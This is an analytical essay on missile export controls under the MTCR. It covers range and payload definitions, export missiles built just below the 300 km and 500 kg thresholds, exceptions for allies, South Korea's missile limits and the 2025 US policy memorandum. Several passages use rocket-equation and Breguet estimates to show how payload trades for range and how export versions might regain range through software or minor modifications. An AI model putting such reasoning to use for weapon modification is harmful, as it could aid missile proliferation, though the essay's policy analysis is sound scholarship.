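The definitions of range and payload do not settle the argument about the M-11, because neither specifies what the other quantity should be. The entry for complete systems links the two by covering any missile "capable of delivering" at least 500 kg to at least 300 km. The Annex's introduction separately instructs governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review an export, whether of complete rockets and drones or of listed parts, materials and technology that might go into them.

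In the simplest case, the instruction means that a government should ask how far the missile would fly with exactly 500 kg on board, whatever load the maker advertises. Range can be traded for payload, or payload for range. A missile sold with a 400 kg payload and a range of 400 km might be able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, if its structure could bear the extra weight. The MTCR (2017) handbook, which the American government wrote for licensing officers and is not an official text of the regime, gives the example of a small space launcher. It may put less than 500 kg into orbit and yet be able to throw more than 500 kg beyond 300 km, because reaching orbit takes far more speed.

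The instruction does not specify how much modification by the buyer a government should assume. The handbook mentions carrying more or less propellant and "other modifications", and warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ considerably from its maker's specifications. Leaving out part of the warhead takes almost no work, but filling the empty space with fuel takes some engineering. In Wright and Kadyshev's model, lengthening the Scud by 1.3 metres, so that it holds 25 per cent more propellant, and improving its engine slightly gives a range of 500 km with a 700 kg payload, but the result is a different missile. A government that counted every possible rebuild would find few large missiles below the threshold, while one that counted none would again be relying on the maker's specifications.

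The State Department's 1994 energy test sets a sensible limit on how much modification to consider, since it takes the missile as built and changes only the payload. But the test comes from an American fact sheet about an agreement with China, not from the Annex, and each partner decides for itself where to set that limit.

Partners also calculate range themselves. The Annex specifies the weather and the flight path, but the result still depends on the missile's drag, empty weight and fuel consumption, which the manufacturer knows and other governments usually have to estimate. Outside estimates can differ widely. For the M-11 they ran from 120 km to 280 km, and CSIS lists SCALP's range as 550 km in one place and 250 to 400 km in another. The Annex does not require an exporter to publish its calculation or prove it with a test flight.

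The definitions did make it much harder for a partner to defend calculating a cruise missile's range at sea level, since that would now contradict a specific sentence in a text it had agreed to. This is about what the State Department hoped for. In comments that Arms Control Wonk quotes from a congressional audit, it said the new definitions would help members resolve technical questions as they came up.

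Britain appears to have agreed in late 2009 to sell Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, although many in Washington had assumed that there would be no further sales of the missile outside the regime. Lewis inferred the sale from trade reports, a photograph of a Saudi aircraft carrying the missile and a line in a company statement to investors. CSIS now lists Saudi Arabia among the missile's owners. When Lewis wrote in 2011, neither government had confirmed the sale. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Britain had calculated that the missile was below the threshold, or had accepted that it was above and approved the sale as one of the rare exceptions that the Guidelines allow.

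## Missiles designed to fall just below the limits

A manufacturer can avoid most arguments about measurement by building a missile that falls below the threshold however officials measure it. Engineers who design to the limit in this way treat the regime's number as part of the specification, keep range or payload slightly under it, and make the missile as militarily useful as they can in other respects. Chip makers have since done the same with American export limits on AI processors.

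Two other practices can lead to the same advertised range. A seller who advertises 290 km for a missile that flies 400 km as delivered has made a false declaration, which a test flight would expose. A seller who removes much of a missile's usefulness, in a way the buyer cannot easily undo, has really reduced its capability. When a maker designs to the limit, the advertised range is true and the buyer still gets most of what a longer-range missile would have offered. Missiles are harder to classify when their advertised range is true on delivery but the owner could restore their full range with new software or minor workshop modifications.

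### Export missiles with ranges of 280 to 290 km

Several countries have offered missiles with advertised ranges just short of 300 km:

| Missile | Seller | Advertised range | Payload | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E | Russia | 280 km | 480 kg | Armenia, Algeria |
| BrahMos (export version) | India, with Russia | 290 km | Warhead of up to 300 kg | Philippines, Vietnam; Indonesia has signed a preliminary agreement |
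| Black Shaheen | France and Britain | 290 km | Under 500 kg | United Arab Emirates |
| M-11 | China | 280 km | 800 kg | Pakistan, though both governments denied it |

Turkey also has a missile with a range just below the limit. Roketsan's data sheet, *KHAN Missile*, gives a range of 280 km and an accuracy of 10 metres or better.

The Iskander-E, a ballistic missile fired from a truck, is the clearest example. *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, from the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, lists a range and payload just under the thresholds, and Army Technology describes the missile as an export version designed to meet the regime's guidelines. The Russian army's own version flies up to 500 km and carries 480 to 700 kg, according to CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*. Armenia became the first foreign buyer in 2016, and Algeria bought 48 launchers the next year.

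The export version is otherwise a capable weapon. Rosoboronexport advertises an accuracy of 5 to 7 metres with an optical seeker, and manoeuvres that help the missile get past defences. The company suggests parked aircraft, command centres and air-defence batteries as targets. A buyer whose enemy has its airfields within 280 km loses almost nothing by getting the export version. Other buyers lose a lot, because the area a launcher can reach grows with the square of the range. That area is less than a third as large at 280 km as at 500 km.

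It is harder to tell whether the missile is really limited to 280 km. If the export version had the same structure and payload as the Russian one but carried less propellant, it should be much lighter. With a typical exhaust speed of 2,500 metres per second, and losses to gravity and air of about 500, as for the Scud, the rocket equation gives a launch weight of about 3,000 kg for the shorter range, with 30 per cent less propellant than the 3,750 kg Russian version. But Rosoboronexport lists the export missile at 3,800 kg. The engineers may have used a weaker propellant, a heavier casing or ballast. They may also have programmed a less efficient trajectory, though this would not lower the range under the Annex's definition, which assumes the most efficient one. Or the exporter may have printed one weight for both versions.

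Even 500 km may not be the design's natural limit. The ban in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began at that range, and the Iskander replaced a missile that the treaty had eliminated. Hoffmann (2025), in *Missiles*, points out that the treaty's range boundaries were set by political agreement and had no technical basis. Russia may therefore have designed its own version to fit the treaty's limit and the export version to fit the Missile Technology Control Regime's.

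All these missiles stay below the range threshold, but only some stay below the payload threshold. This makes sense because a missile that flies 290 km is in neither category, whatever it carries, while a long-range missile with a light payload falls in Category II, under Item 19. An exporting government may still refuse the sale under its own arms laws, or because it suspects the buyer wants to deliver weapons of mass destruction, but it does not have to treat the complete missile as a listed item.

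The difference also affects what happens after the sale. If a listed item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the MTCR Guidelines require the buyer's government to promise not to modify it without the seller's consent. A complete missile with a range of 290 km is not a listed item, so the seller does not have to ask for that promise, even though this is the kind of missile an owner might want to modify.

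The Iskander-E's parts may be listed, however. The MTCR Annex sorts solid-fuel rocket motors by total impulse, the thrust added up over the burn. Motors between 841,000 and 1.1 million newton-seconds belong in Category II, and larger ones in Category I if they are usable in a Category I missile. By the calculation above, the Iskander-E's motor must deliver at least about 4 million newton-seconds. Since a Category I component normally puts the whole system in Category I, a strict official could classify the Iskander-E there whatever its range. Russia presumably reads the rule differently, perhaps by treating the motor as inseparable from the missile, which would exempt it.

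### BrahMos before and after 2016

BrahMos is a cruise missile that flies at nearly three times the speed of sound. India and Russia began developing it together in 1998 from a Russian anti-ship missile, the Yakhont. The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* explains that they limited its range to 290 km because Russia belonged to the MTCR and India did not. The regime does not restrict what a country builds for itself, but even India's own forces got a 290 km missile because most of its critical systems, including the seeker, were exports from Russia.

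Indian accounts tend to describe the rule as stricter than it was. Shukla's *India tests BrahMos cruise missile at MTCR-busting range of 400 km* describes the regime as prohibiting the transfer of missiles with ranges beyond 300 km to non-members. Because the BrahMos carries a warhead of 300 kg at most, a longer-range version would probably have fallen in Category II, and Russia could have approved the transfer after a case-by-case review. The two governments apparently preferred to keep the missile off the regime's control list. They may also have worried that a longer-range version could carry 500 kg for 300 km if fitted with a heavier warhead, which would have put it in Category I.

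India joined the regime in June 2016. That October, India and Russia agreed to extend the BrahMos's range to more than 600 km, which The Hindu's sources said would take only "slight re-engineering". On 11 March 2017 a BrahMos flew more than 400 km. CSIS's *Extended Range BrahMos Cruise Missile Test Launched* lists a 300 kg warhead for the type. Masterson's *India Boosts Range of BrahMos Cruise Missile* reports that the range later rose to 500 km and that the manufacturer's chief executive credited India's membership in the regime. For a later naval test, India closed an area about 900 km long. Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* takes this as a strong sign that the missile can now fly up to 900 km, but a warning area also has to leave room for a missile that overshoots.

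The first increase is the most informative about the original 290 km, because it came within nine months of India joining the regime. According to Livefist's *‘True’ BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon*, the engineers changed the software in the fire-control system and the mission computer, and made some of the propulsion hardware smaller. The chief executive, Sudhir Kumar Mishra, told Livefist that "existing BrahMos units" would soon be converted to the longer range. If by "units" he meant missiles already built, and not the army regiments that operate them, the airframe was already capable of much of the extra range.

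Indian Defence Review argued the opposite, that a longer range would require more fuel and so a longer or wider missile. This is plausible for 900 km but fits the first increase less well, because the engineers added about 40 per cent to the range in under a year and, according to Livefist, did not enlarge the missile. Smaller propulsion parts could have made room for a little more fuel. New software could have sent the missile along a more efficient path, or let it burn fuel that the older version had left when it came down.

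The 290 km figure therefore came from the rule, and the design could fly farther. It is less certain whether the original missile complied with the rule. The figure was accurate if the smaller parts were essential to keeping the range down, but if software alone held BrahMos to 290 km, its range under the 2002 definition, which assumes the most efficient flight, may have been over 300 km for years.

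The export version's range has not increased. According to CSIS, missiles sold abroad fly only 290 km to stay under the 300 km limit, and Rana (2026), in *After Philippines & Vietnam, BrahMos export queue swells*, still gives that figure. The Philippines signed a $375 million contract in 2022. By November 2026 it had received missiles and Vietnam had signed an agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *BrahMos supplied to Philippines, agreement with Vietnam; other SE Asian nations keen* (2026). Indonesia signed a memorandum in July. Rana puts its purchase at about $200 million for two batteries, while The Express Tribune's *Indonesia to buy BrahMos missiles, Indian govt official says* (2026) gives $630 million for a deal that seems to include air-to-air missiles. None of the three countries belongs to the MTCR, and India is selling them missiles under the same range limit that Russia once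 applied to India.

### Cruise missiles with warheads just under 500 kg

Other missiles stay below the payload threshold but fly much further than 300 km. The Taurus, a German–Swedish air-launched cruise missile, has a range of more than 500 km and a 481 kg warhead. Saab's *TAURUS KEPD 350*, a page from one of its makers, calls it a Category II weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)* (2022) gives the American JASSM-ER a "1000-pound class" warhead, or about 450 kg, and a range of more than 500 nautical miles (926 km), but does not mention its MTCR category.

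These warheads may weigh what they do for reasons other than the regime. A thousand pounds is a traditional size for American bombs, and the shorter-range JASSM, which flies 370 km, has the same warhead. The weight a fighter aircraft can lift is also limited. The evidence of designing to the limit is a little stronger for the Taurus, since 481 kg is not a round number in kilograms or pounds and its maker advertises the missile's category under the regime, but neither fact proves that the engineers started from the threshold.

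A missile with a small enough payload stays in Category II even if it flies 926 km. But the Annex defines payload to include fuzes and removable equipment such as jammers, as well as the warhead. The Taurus has a margin of 19 kg for these additional items, and the JASSM-ER has about 50 kg. If the Taurus has 20 kg of such equipment outside its warhead, it belongs in Category I.

The instruction to consider the trade-off between range and payload makes it even harder to argue that these missiles fall below the limits. Suppose that 200 kg of the Taurus's 1,400 kg launch weight is fuel, and that an owner replaces 19 kg of the fuel with a heavier warhead. By the Breguet equation the missile loses about a tenth of its range, so a missile that flew 500 km would carry 500 kg for about 450 km. The JASSM-ER could lose two-thirds of its range and still fly more than 300 km. A maker can reply, perhaps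 correctly, that the warhead bay has no room for a larger warhead or that the airframe could not bear it. But both cruise missiles would very probably fail the energy test that the American government applied to China's ground-to-ground missiles in 1994.

Kubiak (2019), in *Missile control*, argues that the lower priority the regime gave to cruise missiles ultimately allowed them to spread. Sales of these two seem to have been somewhat selective, though. Army Recognition's *Taurus KEPD 350* lists Germany, Spain and South Korea as owners, and CSIS's *JASSM / JASSM ER* lists Australia, Finland and Poland besides the United States. All are MTCR partners, as is Italy, to which the United States has proposed selling the JASSM-ER, according to Janes. None of the buyers in the table of 280–290 km missiles is a partner. We would expect this pattern if governments reviewed Category II sales seriously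 and treated missiles below 300 km as ordinary weapons. But most of the partners are also American allies, which would probably have got these two missiles without any regime.

### Telling restraint from relabelling

There is no physical reason to choose a range of 290 km over 310 km, so the cluster is hard to explain without the threshold. Where a maker also has a longer-range version, which buyers would presumably have preferred, the threshold seems to have reduced the range of the missiles it exported. Russia keeps a 500 km Iskander and sells one that flies 280 km. India's air force has a BrahMos that Janes estimates can fly 450 to 500 km, while the version sold to the Philippines has a range of 290 km.

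But makers also knew from the threshold how far a missile could fly without being listed, and they built almost exactly up to that limit. The threshold may even have raised some ranges. A firm that would have settled for 200 km had a reason to extend its design to 290 km, since doing so brought no extra scrutiny under the regime. Comparing export missiles with longer-range versions cannot reveal this effect. Early design studies might reveal it by showing what range the engineers wanted before anyone consulted the export rules.

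The value of reducing a missile's range to meet the limits depends mainly on how hard the reduction is to undo. A shorter motor or smaller fuel tank is a real restraint, because the owner would need something close to a missile factory to reverse it. If the export version has the same motor and tanks as the original and differs only in software, the maker has done little more than relabel it. The most useful evidence would be the propellant weight and internal layout of both versions, the time and money a conversion takes, and radar tracks from test flights to full range. If old missiles gained range without new hardware, that would be almost conclusive evidence that the reduction was easy to undo.

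The regime has no verification requirements (Alberque and Wright, 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*), so nobody has to provide any of this. A seller can still impose its own checks. The DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages foreign arms sales, requires buyers of the JASSM to count their missiles by serial number twice a year. Buyers must keep each missile in a sealed container, which they may open only with an American official present, except in war or a comparable emergency. They may not carry out major repairs themselves. Under these terms, an owner would struggle to enlarge a fuel tank unnoticed. Buyers also may not fit test instruments to the missile, so they cannot easily measure its range themselves.

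## Exceptions for allies and member states

The makers of the Iskander-E and the Taurus kept their missiles under a threshold, but governments have also let particular countries have missiles that they accepted were above both thresholds. The United States kept supplying Trident missiles to Britain because it had promised to do so before the regime existed. India became a member in 2016 without giving up its long-range missiles, though the United States had made earlier applicants give up theirs. South Korea negotiated the gradual removal of American limits on its missiles between 1979 and 2021. Governments have also made exceptions for single sales, as the United States did when Germany wanted to buy Israel's Arrow 3 interceptors.

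### Trident and other commitments older than the regime

Trident, the missile on Britain's nuclear submarines, can carry several nuclear warheads more than 7,000 km, far above the Category I threshold. The United States supplies it under a 1963 agreement that originally covered an older missile, Polaris. According to CSIS, the founders of the MTCR let existing treaty-based cooperation of this kind continue, including technical work within NATO and the European Space Agency.

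In 1993 the United States adopted the regime's starting date, 1987, as a general cut-off. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* explains that American policy was not to encourage a member's missile programme unless the United States had supported it before 1987. In practice, only the British and French nuclear missile programmes qualified. The same cut-off applied to space launchers, and only the programmes of Japan and the European Space Agency met it.

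A cut-off date keeps exceptions few, because no country can be added later. The 1987 cut-off also did little damage to the regime's purpose, since Britain and France had acquired nuclear weapons long before then. But the date had nothing to do with how trustworthy a country was. Australia has been an American ally since 1951 and has no nuclear weapons, but it missed the cut-off. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025), Wilson, who had directed international space policy in Biden's White House, and Swope criticise the United States for treating launcher programmes begun after 1987 like weapons programmes, even in member states in good standing.

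### India's admission in 2016

Countries that applied to join in the 1990s usually had to give something up. Argentina scrapped its Condor II missile before joining in 1993. South Africa abandoned its space launcher and joined in 1995. Brazil, which joined the same year, kept its launcher programme but renounced long-range military missiles. South Korea's wish for missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km put its application at risk, according to the Arms Control Association.

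India kept all its missiles when it joined the regime. It had already tested the Agni-V, which can carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,000 km. India was not realistically going to give up such missiles after its 1998 nuclear tests, so insisting on the old condition would have left a capable supplier outside the regime. The United States had already begun to treat India as a special case. Breaking Defense's *New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales* (2025) reports that the United States exempted India from its ban on exporting space launchers in 2005, eleven years before India became a member.

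China applied to join the regime in 2004 and is still not a member. An opinion article in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, attributes this to geopolitical rivalry. China's dealings with Pakistan over the M-11 missile gave members a more defensible reason to object. Even so, a state with India's missiles and China's politics would surely have found it harder to join than India did.

On paper, membership should not have made it easier for India to buy missile technology. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, points out that the regime's texts do not distinguish between members and non-members on exports. Li argues in *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2000) that if members could share missiles freely, every new member would mean more proliferation. Li attributes the common belief that members can share freely to American law, which waives sanctions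 on missile trade with member states.

Soon after India joined the regime, it agreed with Russia on a longer-range BrahMos, which suggests that governments act on this belief anyway. India promised to control its own exports and in return got help with a longer-range missile, the outcome Li had warned about.

### South Korea's limits, 1979 to 2021

The limits on the missiles South Korea could build came from an agreement with the United States, not from the MTCR, which governs exports. For eleven years, though, the two governments set those limits at the MTCR's thresholds.

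The story began with American air-defence missiles. By 1978, according to RANE's *Unintended Consequences* (2001), South Korean engineers had converted Nike Hercules interceptors into ballistic missiles with ranges of 150 to 250 km. South Korea wanted American technology for more missiles, and in 1979 it accepted a range limit of 180 km in return. The two governments later loosened the limits five times:

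| Date | Range limit for ballistic missiles | Payload limit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | American help with missile development |
| January 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | American support for MTCR membership |
| October 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter ranges | Higher payload limit for drones |
| November 2017 | 800 km | None | |
| July 2020 | 800 km | None | Solid-fuel space launchers permitted |
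| May 2021 | None | None | |

Records from the time show that the 300 km step came in 2001, although CSIS and Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* both date it to 1997. In the State Department's *New Republic of Korea Missile Guidelines* (2001), the department's spokesman said on 17 January that Seoul had announced the new guidelines that day. Wagner (2001), in *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*, reported that the announcement followed five years of talks. In 1998 the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel that advised Congress, still described South Korea as bound to 180 km. The talks were under way in 1997, which may explain the mistake.

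The 2001 agreement let South Korea build missiles up to the MTCR threshold, and it joined the regime that March. The commission thought that Seoul wanted membership partly to gain some independence from Washington on missiles, and partly to get rocket technology from other members. Seoul also wanted missiles that could reach all of North Korea from launch sites well behind the front, which a 300 km range did not allow. South Korean planners wanted much more range than the minimum the Pentagon had assumed in 1983.

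The 2012 revision raised the range limit to 800 km and tied the payload limit to range. A missile with the full 800 km range could carry only 500 kg, but one with a shorter range could carry more, according to the Arms Control Association. The old limits had also produced an odd result for drones. A few months before the revision, the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* (2012) described a planned Korean drone that might never fly with full tanks. It would hold 2,000 kg of fuel, and an owner could replace some of that with a 500 kg warhead and still fly it more than 300 km. South Korean media reported that the deal raised the payload limit for drones from 500 kg to 2,500 kg and set no limit on their range, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Extends Missile Range*.

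Removing the payload limit in 2017 could also weaken the range limit, because a missile that can carry a heavy load for 800 km can carry a light one much further. For example, a single-stage missile might carry two tonnes for 800 km, with an exhaust speed of 2,500 metres per second, losses of 500 metres per second to gravity and air resistance, and an empty structure weighing 12 per cent as much as its propellant. By the rocket equation, it would need about 8.2 tonnes of propellant. Cutting the payload to 500 kg would raise the ratio of launch mass to burnout mass from 3.7 to 6.5, and the range to between 1,600 and 1,800 km, depending on how the losses change. So unless officials measured range with a light payload on board, the remaining 800 km limit no longer restrained South Korea much.

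In July 2020 the United States and South Korea dropped the ban on South Korean solid-fuel space launchers. According to VOA, the United States had imposed it out of concern that solid fuel could lead to bigger rockets and a regional arms race. The day after the announcement, President Moon Jae-in called for "missile sovereignty", and on 21 May 2021 the two governments ended the limits on South Korea's missiles altogether.

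CSIS sees the whole sequence of revisions as a practical necessity, given what South Korea needed against the North and what it could already build. The timing supports this, at least for 2017, when the payload limit was lifted shortly after North Korea's sixth nuclear test. But the limits lasted 42 years, and the 180 km limit was in place for more than half of that time, even though South Korea had built missiles with longer ranges before it signed. It probably accepted the limits for so long because it relied on the United States for technology and protection. None of the revisions broke the MTCR's rules, which govern exports, but they left South Korea, like India when it joined, as a member with missiles well above the threshold.

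### Arrow and the trouble with interceptors

An interceptor is a fast rocket with a light payload, built to hit an incoming missile or aircraft. It becomes a ballistic missile when fired at a ground target with a heavier payload, as the Nike Hercules showed. The presumption of denial applies whatever a system's purpose, so an exporter cannot avoid it by pointing out that an interceptor is defensive.

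Li estimated the speed and range of a ship-launched interceptor that Japan and the United States began researching together in 1999. With its own payload, a small device that destroys its target by collision, the interceptor would reach 4.5 km per second and could fly about 2,500 km if fired as a surface-to-surface missile. With 500 kg on board, its speed would fall to 1.42 km per second and its range to 261 km. That range is below the threshold, but Li's model was approximate, and Li thought a simple improvement to the motor might be enough to reach the threshold.

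Li considered two obstacles to turning the interceptor into a nuclear missile. Its body is only 34 cm wide, while a 500 kg implosion bomb would be 58 to 76 cm wide. The heavier payload would also upset the missile's balance. Li thought neither problem would prevent it from reaching its range, and pointed to Iraq's al-Hussein, which flew as far as its designers intended despite being unstable. But the al-Hussein broke up on the way down, and a missile that does this would be a poor choice for a state with only one bomb.

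The same question arises over Israel's Arrow interceptors, which the United States has long helped to develop and build although Israel is not a member of the regime. A bill for the 2026 fiscal year authorised $100 million for the newest version, Arrow 3, according to FDD Action's *FY26 NDAA Resource Guide*. Van Diepen explains that the programme predates the MTCR and that the United States treated it as an exception, under various safeguards. American help for Arrow therefore has much the same basis as American help for Trident.

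No promise from before 1987 covers selling Arrow 3 to other countries. For years the State Department opposed such sales, arguing that a buyer could turn the booster into an offensive missile. In August 2023 the United States approved a sale to Germany worth about $3.5 billion.

Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS and wrote its essay on the MTCR, finds the old objection that interceptors could be converted into offensive missiles peculiar, because interceptors cost far more than offensive missiles of similar range and offensive missiles are easy to obtain. This is convincing for Germany, which already owns the Taurus cruise missile and has no use for a converted interceptor. It would have been less convincing for South Korea in the 1970s, when interceptors were what it could get. The sale of Arrow 3 to Germany looks safe because of what we know about Germany, so it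 provides little evidence about whether Arrow 3 would be safe in other countries.

### The memorandum of January 2025

On 3 January 2025, 17 days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed a memorandum that allowed many more such decisions. It replaced the 1993 policy and took effect immediately. The text is not public, so outsiders have to rely on a White House fact sheet and officials' statements.

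Under the memorandum, officials should be more flexible when they review exports of some Category I military missiles, drones and space launchers to "certain partners with strong export control systems", and should "facilitate support" for those exports. "Partners" here means friendly countries, not only MTCR members, and the fact sheet does not name them. The general policy of not supporting non-members that want to develop or acquire Category I military missiles remains, but it does not cover space launchers. Van Diepen writes that the memorandum apparently ends the traditional ban on all Category I exports to non-members. That seems right for launchers and possibly for drones, but the old rule for missiles looks mostly intact.

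AUKUS is the only arrangement with allies that the fact sheet names. Under this 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and all three share other military technology. A former official told Breaking Defense that AUKUS was "a special pain point". The United States was working with Britain and Australia on submarines armed with conventional missiles while refusing to sell them liquid-fuelled stages for space rockets. The same official said that the changes on space technology were also meant to suit South Korea. The policy seems to be meant for India too, since Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, chose to announce it in New Delhi.

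The fact sheet still rules out transfers of "complete production facilities" with everything a country needs to make a Category I system independently, but it may allow transfers of less complete ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes the regime's own ban as covering specially designed facilities for Category I drones and their major subsystems, with no requirement that a facility be complete. Van Diepen reads the memorandum as reaffirming that ban. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) reads it as narrowing the ban, which fits the wording better. A plant that assembled missiles around imported American engines would not be "complete", so the United States could perhaps now supply one. If so, this matters more than any sale of finished missiles,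 because it could create new suppliers.

### What has happened to it since

A memorandum of this kind stays in force until a later president overturns it, and Donald Trump does not appear to have done so. In April 2025 he signed an order, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, that similarly directs the State and Defense Departments to re-evaluate the MTCR's restrictions on Category I items and consider supplying some of them to "certain partners". The change that followed in September covered only drones.

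It is hard to find an export that clearly resulted from the memorandum. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, lists American approvals of Tomahawk cruise missiles for Australia, Japan and the Netherlands among the results of the reforms since 2018. But the approvals for Australia and Japan came in 2023, under the old policy. The Dutch approval came in April 2025, and nobody has publicly tied it to the memorandum. Karako, writing after the September change, was unsure whether officials had meaningfully implemented the memorandum.

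The centre suggests one reason why they may not have. Licensing officers tend to be cautious, and since nobody has published which countries qualify, they are likely to keep refusing applications. Companies that expect a refusal will not spend money on applying. For this reason, Wilson and Swope had asked the new administration to publish a list of qualifying countries.

AUKUS shows how slowly the rules have changed. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to trade many defence goods without a licence, but the list of excluded technologies includes almost everything the MTCR covers. Companies asked the State Department to shorten that part of the list. The department refused in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule issued that December, because it did not want exporters deciding for themselves what counted as a part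 "for use in rocket systems". *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (Embree and Fein, 2026), a July paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that the arrangement still excluded almost all missile technology.

The refusal does not strictly contradict the memorandum, because an item on the excluded list still needs a licence and the memorandum is about how officials decide on licences. The department found that the list kept about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and Britain from using the exemption. These requests covered all kinds of technology, not just missiles, and the department handled them in 16.6 days on average. That is a fairly small burden for anyone who applies, though the average leaves out companies that never apply.

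### Should close allies get a presumption of approval?

Karako thinks the memorandum was too timid because it left the strong presumption of denial in place. The CSIS essay proposes replacing it with a strong presumption of approval for close allies, whether they want to buy long-range missiles or build them. Strict controls would remain for rivals such as China.

The argument for selling conventional missiles to allies is that doing so would serve the regime's original purpose better than refusing. The regime treats missiles like the nuclear weapons they might carry, but most countries now want them for precise attacks with ordinary explosives. An ally with enough such missiles could hope to defeat an invasion, and so discourage one, without anyone threatening nuclear retaliation. An ally that lacks them and doubts American protection has a reason to want its own nuclear weapons. Karako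 notes that Abe Shinzo, the former Japanese prime minister, suggested in February 2022 that Japan might have to consider sharing American nuclear weapons, and that polls in South Korea show similar support.

Two former officials of Biden's National Security Council, Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, defend the memorandum on much the same grounds in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They add that the favoured countries would have to protect what they received, and that other countries would have a reason to tighten their export controls to qualify. AUKUS is evidence for this last point, since Britain and Australia strengthened their controls to get their exemption.

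South Korea is the best test of the claim that better conventional missiles reduce a country's desire for nuclear weapons, because its missile limits ended in stages. If the claim were right, we might expect that desire to have weakened after 2017 or 2021. Yet Karako cites South Korean polls as evidence that allies are tempted by nuclear weapons. North Korea's arsenal was growing throughout, so support might have been even higher without the missiles, and polls are a poor guide to what a government will do. South Korea has not restarted the nuclear weapons programme it pursued in the 1970s. But that programme ran alongside its first efforts to build missiles, which suggests that a frightened country may want both.

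There is also a risk on the other side. A missile that can carry two tonnes for 800 km could deliver even the heaviest first bomb in the 1983 estimate. So the weapons that are supposed to make an ally feel safe without a bomb would also give it a way to deliver one if it changed its mind. Karako could fairly reply that Japan and South Korea can build such missiles without American help. In their case the risk from an American sale is small, but so is the chance that a refusal would keep them from having missiles. (Karako also argues that refusals created rival suppliers, a claim about the regime's whole record.)

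Van Diepen, who spent a career on American non-proliferation policy, worries more about other exporters. The memorandum relies on each member's freedom to decide what the Guidelines permit. If the United States uses that freedom to arm its friends, it will find it harder to object when other countries arm theirs, some of which will be American enemies. Van Diepen expects those exporters to describe much of this trade as help with space launchers. The United States has opposed Iranian and North Korean launches on the grounds that a launcher and a ballistic missile are essentially the same thing. Supplying launchers to non-members that it will not supply with missiles would weaken that argument. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that sharing missiles with friends was a policy choice, but that the White House was wrong to present it as non-proliferation.

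Governments and scholars do argue from precedent in this way. In June 2000 Li cited the American–Japanese interceptor as an example and warned that China would conclude that the regime existed to constrain it. But five months later China made its broadest promise yet on missile exports, and in 2004 it applied to join the regime. China seems to have cared more about relief from American sanctions than about whether the United States was consistent.

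American strictness also did little to restrain other suppliers. The United States objected to the Black Shaheen, but France and Britain sold it anyway. Russia, itself a member of the regime, helped South Korea with space launchers when the United States would not. Wilson and Swope conclude that neither friends nor rivals ever adopted the strict American reading. Iran and North Korea, which have supplied Russia with drones and missiles for its war in Ukraine, never accepted the rules, and an American exception for Australia seems unlikely to affect them.

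These cases count against the idea that other countries follow America's example. Van Diepen makes a narrower point about whether the United States can still persuade them. In 1994 it could tell China that the M-11 was above the threshold because of the energy it could generate, regardless of who sold or bought it. An official explaining why a similar missile is acceptable for one buyer but not another has a weaker case, and will have to rely more on sanctions and side payments. So far no government seems to have cited the memorandum to justify its own sale, but this is weak evidence because the United States has hardly used the memorandum.

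A presumption of approval also needs a list of countries, which is harder to draw up than Karako's phrase "close allies" suggests. Wilson and Swope suggest starting with NATO, America's other treaty allies and the countries that American law treats as "major non-NATO allies", such as Israel, New Zealand and Taiwan. They would also consider defence partners such as India and frontline states such as Ukraine, but would leave out any country that sides with America's adversaries or might let the technology leak. These groups contain more than 50 countries, so even with some left out, exports would hardly be limited to the "rare occasions" that the Guidelines allow. A bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2025 would end the presumption of denial for NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and every major non-NATO ally, according to congress.wiki's *To amend the Arms Export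 Control Act* (2025). Pakistan has been a major non-NATO ally since 2004, and in December 2024 a senior White House official warned that it was working on missiles that could reach the United States.

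## Whether a large drone counts as a missile

With large drones, the United States went further than making an exception for an ally. It argued that a whole class of vehicles did not belong under the strict rule, whoever was buying. It first tried to persuade the other partners to change the regime's texts, and when that failed, it changed how it applied them.

The problem arises because the regime's founders left out manned aircraft but included drones. As Spector notes, the Guidelines counted target and reconnaissance drones as missiles from the start, along with cruise missiles. This mattered little while most such drones were small. The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American drone, can watch an area for many hours and fire missiles at targets. But it carries well over 500 kg and flies much further than 300 km, so it belongs in Category I with the Tomahawk cruise missile, even though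 it lands on a runway and can be reused. An F-16 fighter carries more and flies faster, but it is outside the regime because it has a pilot.

The regime covers an aircraft only if it flies without a pilot on board. The American control list includes equipment that converts a manned aircraft into a drone, so installing a kit can bring the same airframe under the regime.

### Ford's argument that the rule caught the wrong objects

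Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who led the American effort, argued in *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ford, 2019) that drones had developed so much since the 1980s that many now met the Category I definition without posing the danger it was meant to address. In his view, refusing to sell them also did no good, because sellers outside the regime would supply them with less scrutiny, and the regime might eventually collapse if it could not adapt.

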